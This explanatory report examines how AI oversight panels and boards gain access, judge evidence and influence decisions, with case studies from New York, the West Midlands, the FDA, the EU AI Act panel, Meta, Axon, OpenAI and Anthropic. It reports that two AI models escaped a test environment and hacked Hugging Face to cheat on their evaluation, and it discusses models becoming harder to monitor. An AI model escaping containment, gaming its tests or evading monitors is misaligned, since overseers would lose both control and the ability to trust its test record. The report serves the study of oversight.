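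In all the debate experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. But a panel on AI must often judge work whose quality is in dispute, such as a proposed test that may or may not reveal a dangerous behaviour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced AI safety researchers agree about such work. Its benchmark, from the AI company Anthropic, consists of 92 pairs of research proposals, each labelled with the one experts preferred. Other researchers would match that label an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

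The 77% figure covers only the clearest cases. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. Before any discussion or selection, two researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about after discussion.

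Discussion did not generally increase agreement among the researchers. They first scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's judgements with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement across all judgements was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

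For a panel, the researchers' disagreement is perhaps more worrying than the AI models' scores. Two well-qualified members may give opposite advice on the same proposal, so a convening body that picked one of them would get an answer that depended heavily on whom it picked. Agreement also wouldn't show that the researchers were right, since nobody knows which proposals would have produced useful research. The researchers may have valued different things, in which case neither was mistaken. Judging a plan may also be harder than judging finished safety tests, which have results to examine.

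A panel also cannot safely hand the task to an AI model for now. Every model that Baig and colleagues tested, except Fable 5, scored within the range that guessing would produce. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

### When the tests reveal less

A panel that cannot understand how a model works has to rely on how the model behaves in tests, so it is important that someone would notice bad behaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported that recent models are becoming harder to monitor (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

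A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behavior when monitors catch less misbehavior. Suppose one model in five would misbehave during a set of tests, and monitors would catch 90% of those models. A model with a clean record then has about a 2% chance of having misbehaved. If monitors would catch only half of them, the chance is about 11%. The record looks the same in both cases, so the panel needs to know the detection rate as well as the result.

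Debate can't expose a model's misconduct if neither the sponsor nor the agency's staff noticed it. The honest debaters in these experiments won by quoting a passage that the judge had not seen, but here neither side would have any evidence to show the panel.

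## Public panels set over AI systems

At least four public panels set over AI systems have left enough of a record to compare with the four tests. They are a New York City task force on algorithms, a police ethics committee in England's West Midlands, an FDA committee on digital health, and the Scientific Panel for the European Union's AI Act.

These accounts, like the earlier cases of agencies bypassing or replacing their panels, can show how a panel fails but not how often. Journalists mostly write about a panel when it is new or when its members quarrel with the people who convened it. The four panels also differ in task, country and date, so comparing them cannot establish that any single feature made one do better than another.

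### New York: a task force with almost no systems to examine

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of New York's City Council, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this would create security risks and let people game the systems. A later draft would have required a public list of systems and their purposes. The council dropped that requirement too, and in December it voted 47 to 0 for a bill that created a task force and required no disclosure, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019).

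The Automated Decision Systems Task Force had 20 volunteer members, including researchers who study algorithmic fairness. They had 18 months to recommend how the city should choose which systems to review, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and respond when a system harmed one group more than others. They spent much of the first year debating what counts as an automated decision system.

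Task force members from outside the New York City government kept asking to see real automated decision systems (ADS). In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor announced the task force, two of these members told the City Council that the city had not identified "even a single system" (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). They added that the task force had been developing "ADS Cards", a form on which developers and operators would describe each system. The city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons the two members called unclear.

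Officials cited privacy and security as reasons for refusing to share information. Stoyanovich and Barocas replied that the task force could weigh those concerns only if it knew basic details of actual systems. They asked the council to give members a legal right to request information if the city kept refusing. One day before the hearing, officials suggested that they might provide two examples at some point.

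At the same hearing, the task force's chair revealed that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the members or the public. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) partly blamed agencies' habit of keeping their suppliers' technology secret. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, published its own chart of systems, compiled from press reports and other public documents.

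Members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force reviewed four examples in all, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments. They never agreed on a definition of an automated decision system. The task force explained in its final report (2019) that the law's wording was so broad it arguably covered spreadsheets and internet searches. Members collected more than 400 recommendations and condensed them into eight. To reach consensus, they sometimes chose a general recommendation over a specific one.

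The report's recommendations are very general. It proposes a central body to guide agencies, but members could not agree on giving that body enforcement powers. It also asks agencies to publish information about their most important systems "where legally permissible". The report did not lead to the hoped-for changes in particular systems, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*.

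The membership of the task force may have contributed to this. Nine of the 20 members represented city bodies, including the police department. When a group decides by consensus, each member has nearly a veto, so an agency could have blocked a recommendation that affected its own systems. The final report does not record who objected to what, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

The task force did have some effect. On the day its report came out, the mayor created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A week later, another council member introduced a bill to require yearly reports on the systems agencies use. This revived the idea of a list, which the council had dropped two years earlier. Rashida Richardson, who edited *Confronting Black Boxes*, told Nextgov that the new post was just an effort for the city "to seem like they did something". Whittaker told the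 radio station WNYC, in *New York City Created A Task Force*, that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

Both critics had campaigned for more disclosure, and Whittaker was a party to the dispute, but the official report confirms their main complaint, since it mentions only four reviewed examples. Several members had the training to judge what they asked to see, but the task force did not get adequate access. In Burrell's terms, the obstacle was secrecy. Whether these members could have understood the systems remains unknown, because they saw so few.

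### West Midlands: advice the police often took

West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build statistical tools, including one that forecasts which offenders will go on to commit more harmful crimes. In 2019 the region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, created an ethics committee to review the lab's projects. The committee's task is to advise both the commissioner and the chief constable, who runs the force (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference*, 2019).

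The members, who include academics, lay people and police representatives, meet about every three months. They read briefing papers, question the data scientists and then advise the force to approve a project, change it, reject it or come back with more information. The chief constable decides what to do. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, but the commissioner's office publishes most of its papers and minutes.

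*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of the committee's influence. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives, and compared the interviews with the committee's minutes. The study is not independent, because Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began and the minutes in West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2022) list Claire Paterson-Young as a member. Interviewees may have spoken more favourably about the committee than they would have to outside researchers, although the researchers promised them anonymity.

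Even so, the interviews contain specific examples that an outsider could check. The best concerns Most Serious Violence, a tool meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers said its predictions were 54% accurate, and the committee repeatedly replied that this was not good enough. The developers then found an error in the code, and the true figure was much lower. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

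The committee did not find the error, but 54% was already too low for a tool that could bring police to someone's door. As Sterz and colleagues argue, an overseer can recognise an unacceptable risk without fully understanding the system.

The committee also changed the tool that forecasts more harmful crime. Members worried that stop-and-search records would bias the tool against the groups that officers stop most often. The lab removed the records of searches that had found nothing, and a police interviewee said the tool worked just as well afterwards. Members also asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity. The lab tested this and concluded that it could not.

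Others were less positive. One committee member said that the lab sometimes made revisions that did not address the problem because its staff had not understood the criticism. Another hoped the advice was making a difference but could not tell whether it was. A police interviewee complained instead that finished tools sat unused because colleagues were waiting for permission that the committee had no power to give. If so, the committee had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though it had no formal authority.

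How often the police followed the advice is unknown. One member spoke of "numerous projects" that stopped, but Oswald and colleagues found no public document that records, for each project, whether the force followed the committee's recommendation. Researchers could calculate an agreement rate for the FDA only because both its panels' votes and its decisions are public. The committee already keeps a tracker of projects and recommendations, and adding a published column for outcomes would let anyone calculate the same rate for the West Midlands.

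### What the committee missed in its own file

The harmful-crime forecast also tests the members' ability to judge. In November 2022 the lab gave the committee an evaluation that put the tool's overall accuracy at 92%. The tool had flagged 75% of the people who went on to more harmful crime and left 93% of the others unflagged. But only 38% of the people it flagged had gone on to such crime, a share that had fallen since the first tests. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

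| Out of 1,000 offenders | Went on to more harmful crime | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

A tool that flagged nobody would have been right about 946 of the 1,000 people, or 94.6%, which is better than 92%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the event is rare. The important number for the committee was the share of flagged people who had not gone on to more harmful crime within the two years the tool's predictions cover, which was about six in ten. Some of them may have done so later.

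The minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall from the first tests, though a member may have raised it without it being recorded. Oswald and colleagues suggest that the silence may show how hard it is to interpret changes in such statistics. The figures were in the file, so neither secrecy nor the opacity of machine learning explains the silence. A table showing numbers of people instead of percentages might have been enough to start a discussion. The lab had also rebuilt the tool that year, and early results showed a large improvement.

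Members had less information about how officers would use the tools. In July 2021 they complained that it was "really hard" to assess a model's ethical impact without knowing this. The data scientists who presented the projects did not control their use, and no clear rule required a project to return to the committee once it was live. According to the lab's evaluation, officers who manage offenders did not use the harmful-crime forecast much. The committee may therefore have improved a tool without changing many decisions about people.

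The committee is more independent than New York's task force in one respect, because the commissioner who appoints its chair and provides its staff is separate from the force whose tools it reviews. The commissioner still has a stake in the force's reputation, but it is smaller than the chief constable's.

### The FDA's committee on digital health

New York's task force had too few systems to examine, and the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee deliberately began with no systems to examine. Its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, was about medical devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had yet authorised, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

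The FDA asked for advice on the whole life of these products. Its *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) lists the topics as testing before sale, risk management, and monitoring after sale. Members therefore had no sponsor's application to assess and no pending FDA decision on a product to support or oppose.

The discussion produced no single clear message. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reported that speakers on the first day sometimes disagreed about the FDA's role. The second day was devoted to monitoring after sale, and members recommended ways to evaluate a device's performance once patients and doctors are using it. Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) concluded from the meeting that the agency might need additional regulatory controls for such devices.

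Monitoring deserves attention because a generative AI device may answer the same question differently at different times, and later updates can change the device. Before it goes on sale, a panel can advise on what the maker should measure afterwards and which results should lead the FDA to act.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for makers of AI-enabled devices. The guidance also covers the whole life of a product. It appeared about seven weeks after the committee's meeting, so staff had probably written much of it beforehand. Any overlap with the members' advice is therefore weak evidence that they influenced it. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health.

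An agreement rate cannot measure this kind of advice, because there is no vote on a product to compare with a decision. Researchers could instead check whether the FDA requires the monitoring that members recommended for the first generative devices it authorises. The members had a chance to influence testing because they met before companies had fixed their tests, when it is still easy to ask for harder ones.

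The committee's independence is harder to assess from outside. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) records an official's statement that all members complied with federal conflict-of-interest law. The public can learn from such a statement that the FDA is satisfied, but not which ties it considered.

### The EU's Scientific Panel and its two powers

The EU's AI Act gives its Scientific Panel a legal route to information, a weaker form of what Stoyanovich and Barocas wanted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act gives the panel its two main powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European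 Commission, 2025) sets out how they work.

| Power | Members who must agree | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a "qualified alert" about a model | a simple majority, or 31 of 60 | start measures or close the alert |
| Ask the Commission to request documents from a developer | one third, or 20 of 60 | prepare the request or refuse it, giving reasons |

The panel can issue a qualified alert, a formal warning, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. One sign that a model meets those conditions is that it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand information from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also lead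 the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

All these enforcement powers belong to the Commission, and it can use at least one of them without an alert. In autumn 2026 it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic without announcing any alert. The main effect of an alert may therefore be to set a deadline, because the AI Office has to process it within two weeks. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. The regulation also doesn't expressly require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it does for refusing a request for documents.

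Only a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, can request documents. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. This is hard to show without knowing what the developer has. Milgrom and Roberts found the same weakness in any overseer who does not know which facts matter.

If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see the documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so if it were based on those documents, at least 28 would have to come from members who had not read them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it means 31 votes could be little more informative than three. The panel's rules also have to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who do not object usually count as agreeing. That would make a majority easier to reach and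 even less informative.

### How independent the EU panel is

During their term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Most members are academics, according to the European Commission, and their expertise includes testing models, cyberattacks and the security of AI companies. On paper, this makes the panel better placed to judge a general-purpose model than any of the other three.

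The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general power to remove them for unwelcome advice. They are therefore safer from dismissal than the vaccine advisers whom Kennedy removed in 2025, but the Commission decides whether to renew panel members' terms after two years.

The panel depends on the Commission more heavily in its daily work. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the secretariat. The Commission chooses who leads each task, after consulting the chair, and pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for this. An alert about a risk the Office had overlooked would therefore depend on unpaid work, and the Office would decide whether to act on the alert.

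### What the EU panel has done so far

The panel soon had a serious case to consider when, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026) reported this in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, including the power to fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover.

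On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these requests as a first test of enforcement. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

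The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that members attended in person. They were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to then mention no qualified alert. The panel may have issued one without an announcement, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

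The panel has had some effect, since companies received legally backed requests that included its questions. But outsiders cannot tell which questions came from the panel or whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway. Nor can they tell from the FDA's voting records whether the agency would have made the same decisions without its panels.

Even a well-founded alert could have little effect for reasons outside the panel's control. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover tests inside a developer's own laboratory, because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission may lack the power to act on the kind of incident that prompted the October meeting.

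Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, Stan reported, fewer than the panel has members. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the computing power used in training and the results of safety tests. Until it does, a panel that asks for documents will mostly receive the developer's own account, with no equivalent of the FDA's staff analysis to compare it with.

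The regulation allows the Commission to appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf, which could partly fill this gap. Those members would learn far more from testing a model than from reading about it. They might also have to judge their own evidence when the panel discussed an alert, so the regulation requires the Commission to remove them from any panel task they could no longer perform impartially.

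## Panels that AI and technology companies set up for themselves

When a company creates its own panel, it is both the convening body and the sponsor, and members have only the rights that the company grants them. Google gave its AI ethics council almost no rights, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board money that the company cannot take back.

### How Meta protected its Oversight Board

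Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when the company faced criticism over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and over hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The board's roughly 20 members, including law professors, journalists and former political leaders, decide whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. The cases come from users' appeals or from Meta itself.

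*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024), by a Stanford law professor, gives the most detailed outside assessment of the board. Meta committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, far more than an FDA committee's budget. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records further funding, and its review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says the trust covers its operations up to 2027.

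Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve fixed terms, only the trustees can remove them, and the board now controls who joins. Douek found that Meta had not captured the board. In one of the board's first cases, Meta restored a post it had removed by mistake and asked the board to drop the case. The board refused because Meta could otherwise escape review by correcting any error the board chose to examine. These protections are much stronger than those of most government panels, but they don't oblige Meta to renew the board's funding when it runs out.

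The charter of Meta's Oversight Board makes the board's decisions on individual posts binding. Meta does not have to follow the board's wider recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The charter does not say how either duty would be enforced, so both depend on Meta choosing to comply.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Board member Kenji Yoshino recalled on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members feared Hun Sen might respond by expelling Facebook from the country. Meta removed the video anyway, but it declined to suspend his accounts, which the board had recommended but not ordered.

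### How often Meta did what the board wanted

In its first year, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company in 70% of its 20 published decisions. When the board selects a case, Meta often reviews the post again and admits a mistake, but the board still announces that it has overturned the company. In 2022, Meta admitted a mistake in 32 of the 50 cases the board had shortlisted (64%). If both percentages applied to the same cases, and every admitted mistake counted as an overturned decision, the board would have forced a different outcome in only about 6% of them. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different years. The 70% rate also doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong in general, because the board chooses which appeals to hear.

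The figures for recommendations have similar problems. The board's five-year review states that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) notes that this is the board's own count and includes partial adoption. In an earlier count, which ran to the end of 2023, Meta had declined 50 of 251 recommendations, or about 20%. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

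Some of this advice was easy to accept. The board told Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. In another case it found that Meta had lost an internal policy for three years and had not enforced it in that time. Douek considers such findings useful, but closer to auditing than to answering the hard questions about free speech that the board was set up for. When Meta asked in 2021 whether Donald Trump's suspension should be permanent, the board upheld the suspension but left Meta to decide how long it should last.

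Even so, Yoshino thinks the recommendations have had more impact than the binding decisions. Many of the binding decisions correct obvious mistakes on single posts, whereas a recommendation can change a rule for everyone. For example, Meta now tells users which rule their post broke. It also agreed to allow an Iranian protest slogan that can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", and posts with the slogan then rose by 29% on the same Instagram pages, groups and accounts. The increase suggests that the advice had a practical effect, though events in Iran may have contributed. A count of posts also does not show whether any of them caused harm.

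The board decides few cases. It issued 45 decisions in its first three years and had issued more than 200 by mid-2026. In late 2022, Meta acted on about 35.6 million pieces of content a day. The board received about 3,500 appeals a day that year, roughly one for every 10,000 actions. The European Court of Human Rights reviewed about 36,000 cases in 2021, when the board reviewed 20. Douek cites the court as the only international human rights tribunal with a budget close to the board's. *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, adds that a decision can take most of a year. Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed the board's creation from inside the company, considers the criticism about case numbers misguided because most of the board's influence comes from its recommendations.

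### What the board could see and judge

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for information. A whistleblower, not the company, revealed the cross-check programme, which gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before removal. As a result, harmful posts sometimes stayed online for days. The board then investigated, published details of the programme and made 32 recommendations. Meta changed how it chose users for the programme and reported that it was clearing most of its review queue much faster.

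In a case about posts on abortion, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the data the company uses to measure how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. Meta has not provided the data. The board could tell that Meta had wrongly removed particular posts, but not whether these were isolated mistakes or part of a pattern.

Meta can also withdraw a question. In 2022 it asked the board for an opinion on content about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* accepted that this was a no-win situation, but pointed out that Russia had been threatening platform employees long before Meta asked for advice. As with the FDA, which can choose not to convene its committees, the panel's charter could not force the question back onto its agenda.

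Meta's Oversight Board had no engineers among its members when Douek reviewed it, yet it improved at least one opaque system. Meta's automated filters were removing pictures that raised awareness of breast cancer because they handled text within images badly. After the board noticed the wrongful removals and raised concerns, Meta's engineers built a new classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. Over 28 days in 2023, it sent about 1,000 extra posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. The members did not need to know how the filter worked to see that it had failed, but it was harder for them to judge whether the repair worked because the numbers came from Meta.

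### Whether AI companies should copy the board

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, proposed that the companies building the most advanced AI models create similar bodies. They argued that legislation is essential but too slow to keep up with the technology. Their minimum requirements include funding that the company cannot revoke, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. The company would also have to respond publicly to binding decisions and advice.

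These features deal mainly with independence and effect. They would protect members from being dismissed as the US vaccine committee was in 2025, but they would not guarantee access to a company's test results or give members the skill to interpret them. On the podcast, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, objected that deciding whether a post is hateful is much easier than deciding whether to develop an AI agent that could replace thousands of workers within days. Few people have the knowledge, time and resources for the second kind of decision.

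An appeals system also relies on people noticing that something has gone wrong. A user whose post disappears knows about it and may complain. If a chatbot helps a criminal plan a cyberattack, the criminal will not appeal and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The Oversight Board's method suits harms that appear in public. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. The method would be less suited to deciding whether a company should release a model.

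Cost is a further difficulty because no company besides Meta has agreed to help fund the board. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the board's co-chairs urged all platforms to accept some form of independent oversight. But Yoshino said that when board members approached other companies, they were repeatedly refused. Rivals saw the board as Meta's creation and could read its published opinions for free. Companies that had considered boards of their own gave Klonick a simpler reason, that their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's.

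Yoshino conceded that a board founded today should not get all its money from one company. He also expected AI companies to wait for a crisis before creating one. Critics worry that a voluntary board could make regulation seem unnecessary. Yoshino replied that he had seen no evidence of this, and that the EU had adopted its Digital Services Act, a law regulating online platforms, even though the board existed. His reply is fair for that one law, but it doesn't show whether the board weakened the case for laws elsewhere.

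### Google's council and Axon's drones

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on matters such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

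Google could defend wanting a politically mixed council, since US law requires balance on federal committees. But it had no agreed procedure for choosing members that it could point to when employees objected, and nothing prevented it from dissolving the council. The council received no work, so its access and judgement were never tested.

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, listened to its AI ethics board for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of Taser-armed drones. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser drones in schools.

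Nine board members resigned, objecting that Axon had gone far beyond the limited police trial they had considered and rejected, and had added constant surveillance of schools. As with aducanumab, the panel had given a clear answer and the convening body had moved to a different proposal. Axon paused the project as the members were leaving, so the threat of a public resignation achieved a pause that the vote had not. However, those members could not use that threat again. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, the use that the board had persuaded the company to avoid in 2019.

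### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned a panel for a much narrower task. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members, say who would choose them or give any criteria.

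In principle, this panel would have had more effect than an FDA committee, because a contract tied money to its verdict. It might also have heard from two well-informed parties with opposed interests, since OpenAI would have gained from a yes and Microsoft from a no. Milgrom and Roberts found that this kind of competition can help an uninformed decision maker. But the panel could act only after OpenAI claimed to have built such a system, so it had no role if the company built one and didn't declare it.

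The members' ability to judge would have depended on the missing criteria. They could have tested a system against the charter's definition by measuring how well it did various jobs, without understanding how it worked, but someone would first have had to choose the jobs. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a 2024 news report that the companies' earlier agreement defined AGI more simply, as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors. An accountant could apply that test more easily than the charter's, but it measures commercial success and would not show whether a system was safe.

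In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April they revised the deal so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The terms he quotes do not mention the panel, so the companies may have kept it for some other purpose, but its verdict no longer affects the revenue share. That effect had been the panel's main power, which the companies had given it by contract six months earlier.

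### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the arrangement as it stood when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the prospectus, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

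The trust's appointees hold four of the seven board seats, which gives them control only if they vote together. Suppose the other three directors want to release a model and the four appointees have doubts about it. If one appointee switches sides, a 4–3 vote against release becomes a 4–3 vote for it. If each appointee independently has a 90% chance of voting against release, all four will do so only about 66% of the time.

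The trustees' independence is uncertain because the founders helped select the first trustees. Yoshino and Lemos also criticised the trustees' one-year terms, the secrecy of the trust's governing agreement and shareholders' little-understood powers to override the trust. They wrote this before the prospectus disclosed some of the agreement's terms, and they were promoting their own board as a better model. Still, a trustee who needs reappointment every year is less secure than a member of Meta's board with a three-year term.

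The trust also has no direct role in reviewing models. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the directors to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees might therefore choose excellent directors who never vote on releasing such a model.

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive but could not make the decision last. The directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode showed that directors may be unable to enforce a decision if staff can threaten to leave and investors support the staff. It was not a test of safety oversight, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

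An agreement with California's attorney general now lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unlike an outside advisory panel, the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, because it belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business. Many foundation directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, warned that the prospect of profits could dazzle them. OpenAI has tried to reduce this risk by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board.

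Normally, an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee must therefore recognise a reason to intervene. If every release required its consent, the committee would have the advantage that Aghion and Tirole found for an overseer who can withhold approval until the evidence is good enough.

### The planned standards authority

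In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information later reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

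*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body with that tentative name. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

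The proposed voluntary AI authority is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but securities law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. It can fine firms or expel them, and expulsion can put a broker out of business. A voluntary AI authority would lack this legal support, so a company that disliked its findings could leave and keep selling its models.

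The authority would at least have more than one funder, which Yoshino wanted for the Oversight Board. Shared funding makes it harder for one company to punish the authority for an unwelcome finding, but it protects less against leniency that benefits all three companies. For example, they would all save money if the required tests were cheap and benefit if the authority defined reportable incidents narrowly.

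### Advising, publishing, vetoing and appointing directors

The powers that companies have granted differ in what they can change and in how a company can get around them.

| Power | Example | What it can change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Axon's ethics board | managers' opinion of a product | the company announces the product anyway |
| Publish | Meta's Oversight Board | the damage to a company's reputation if it refuses advice | the company withholds data, or few people pay attention |
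| Veto | OpenAI's safety committee | one release | the committee does not learn of the danger in time |
| Appoint directors | Anthropic's trust | who controls the company | directors never see the decision, or cannot resist staff and investors |

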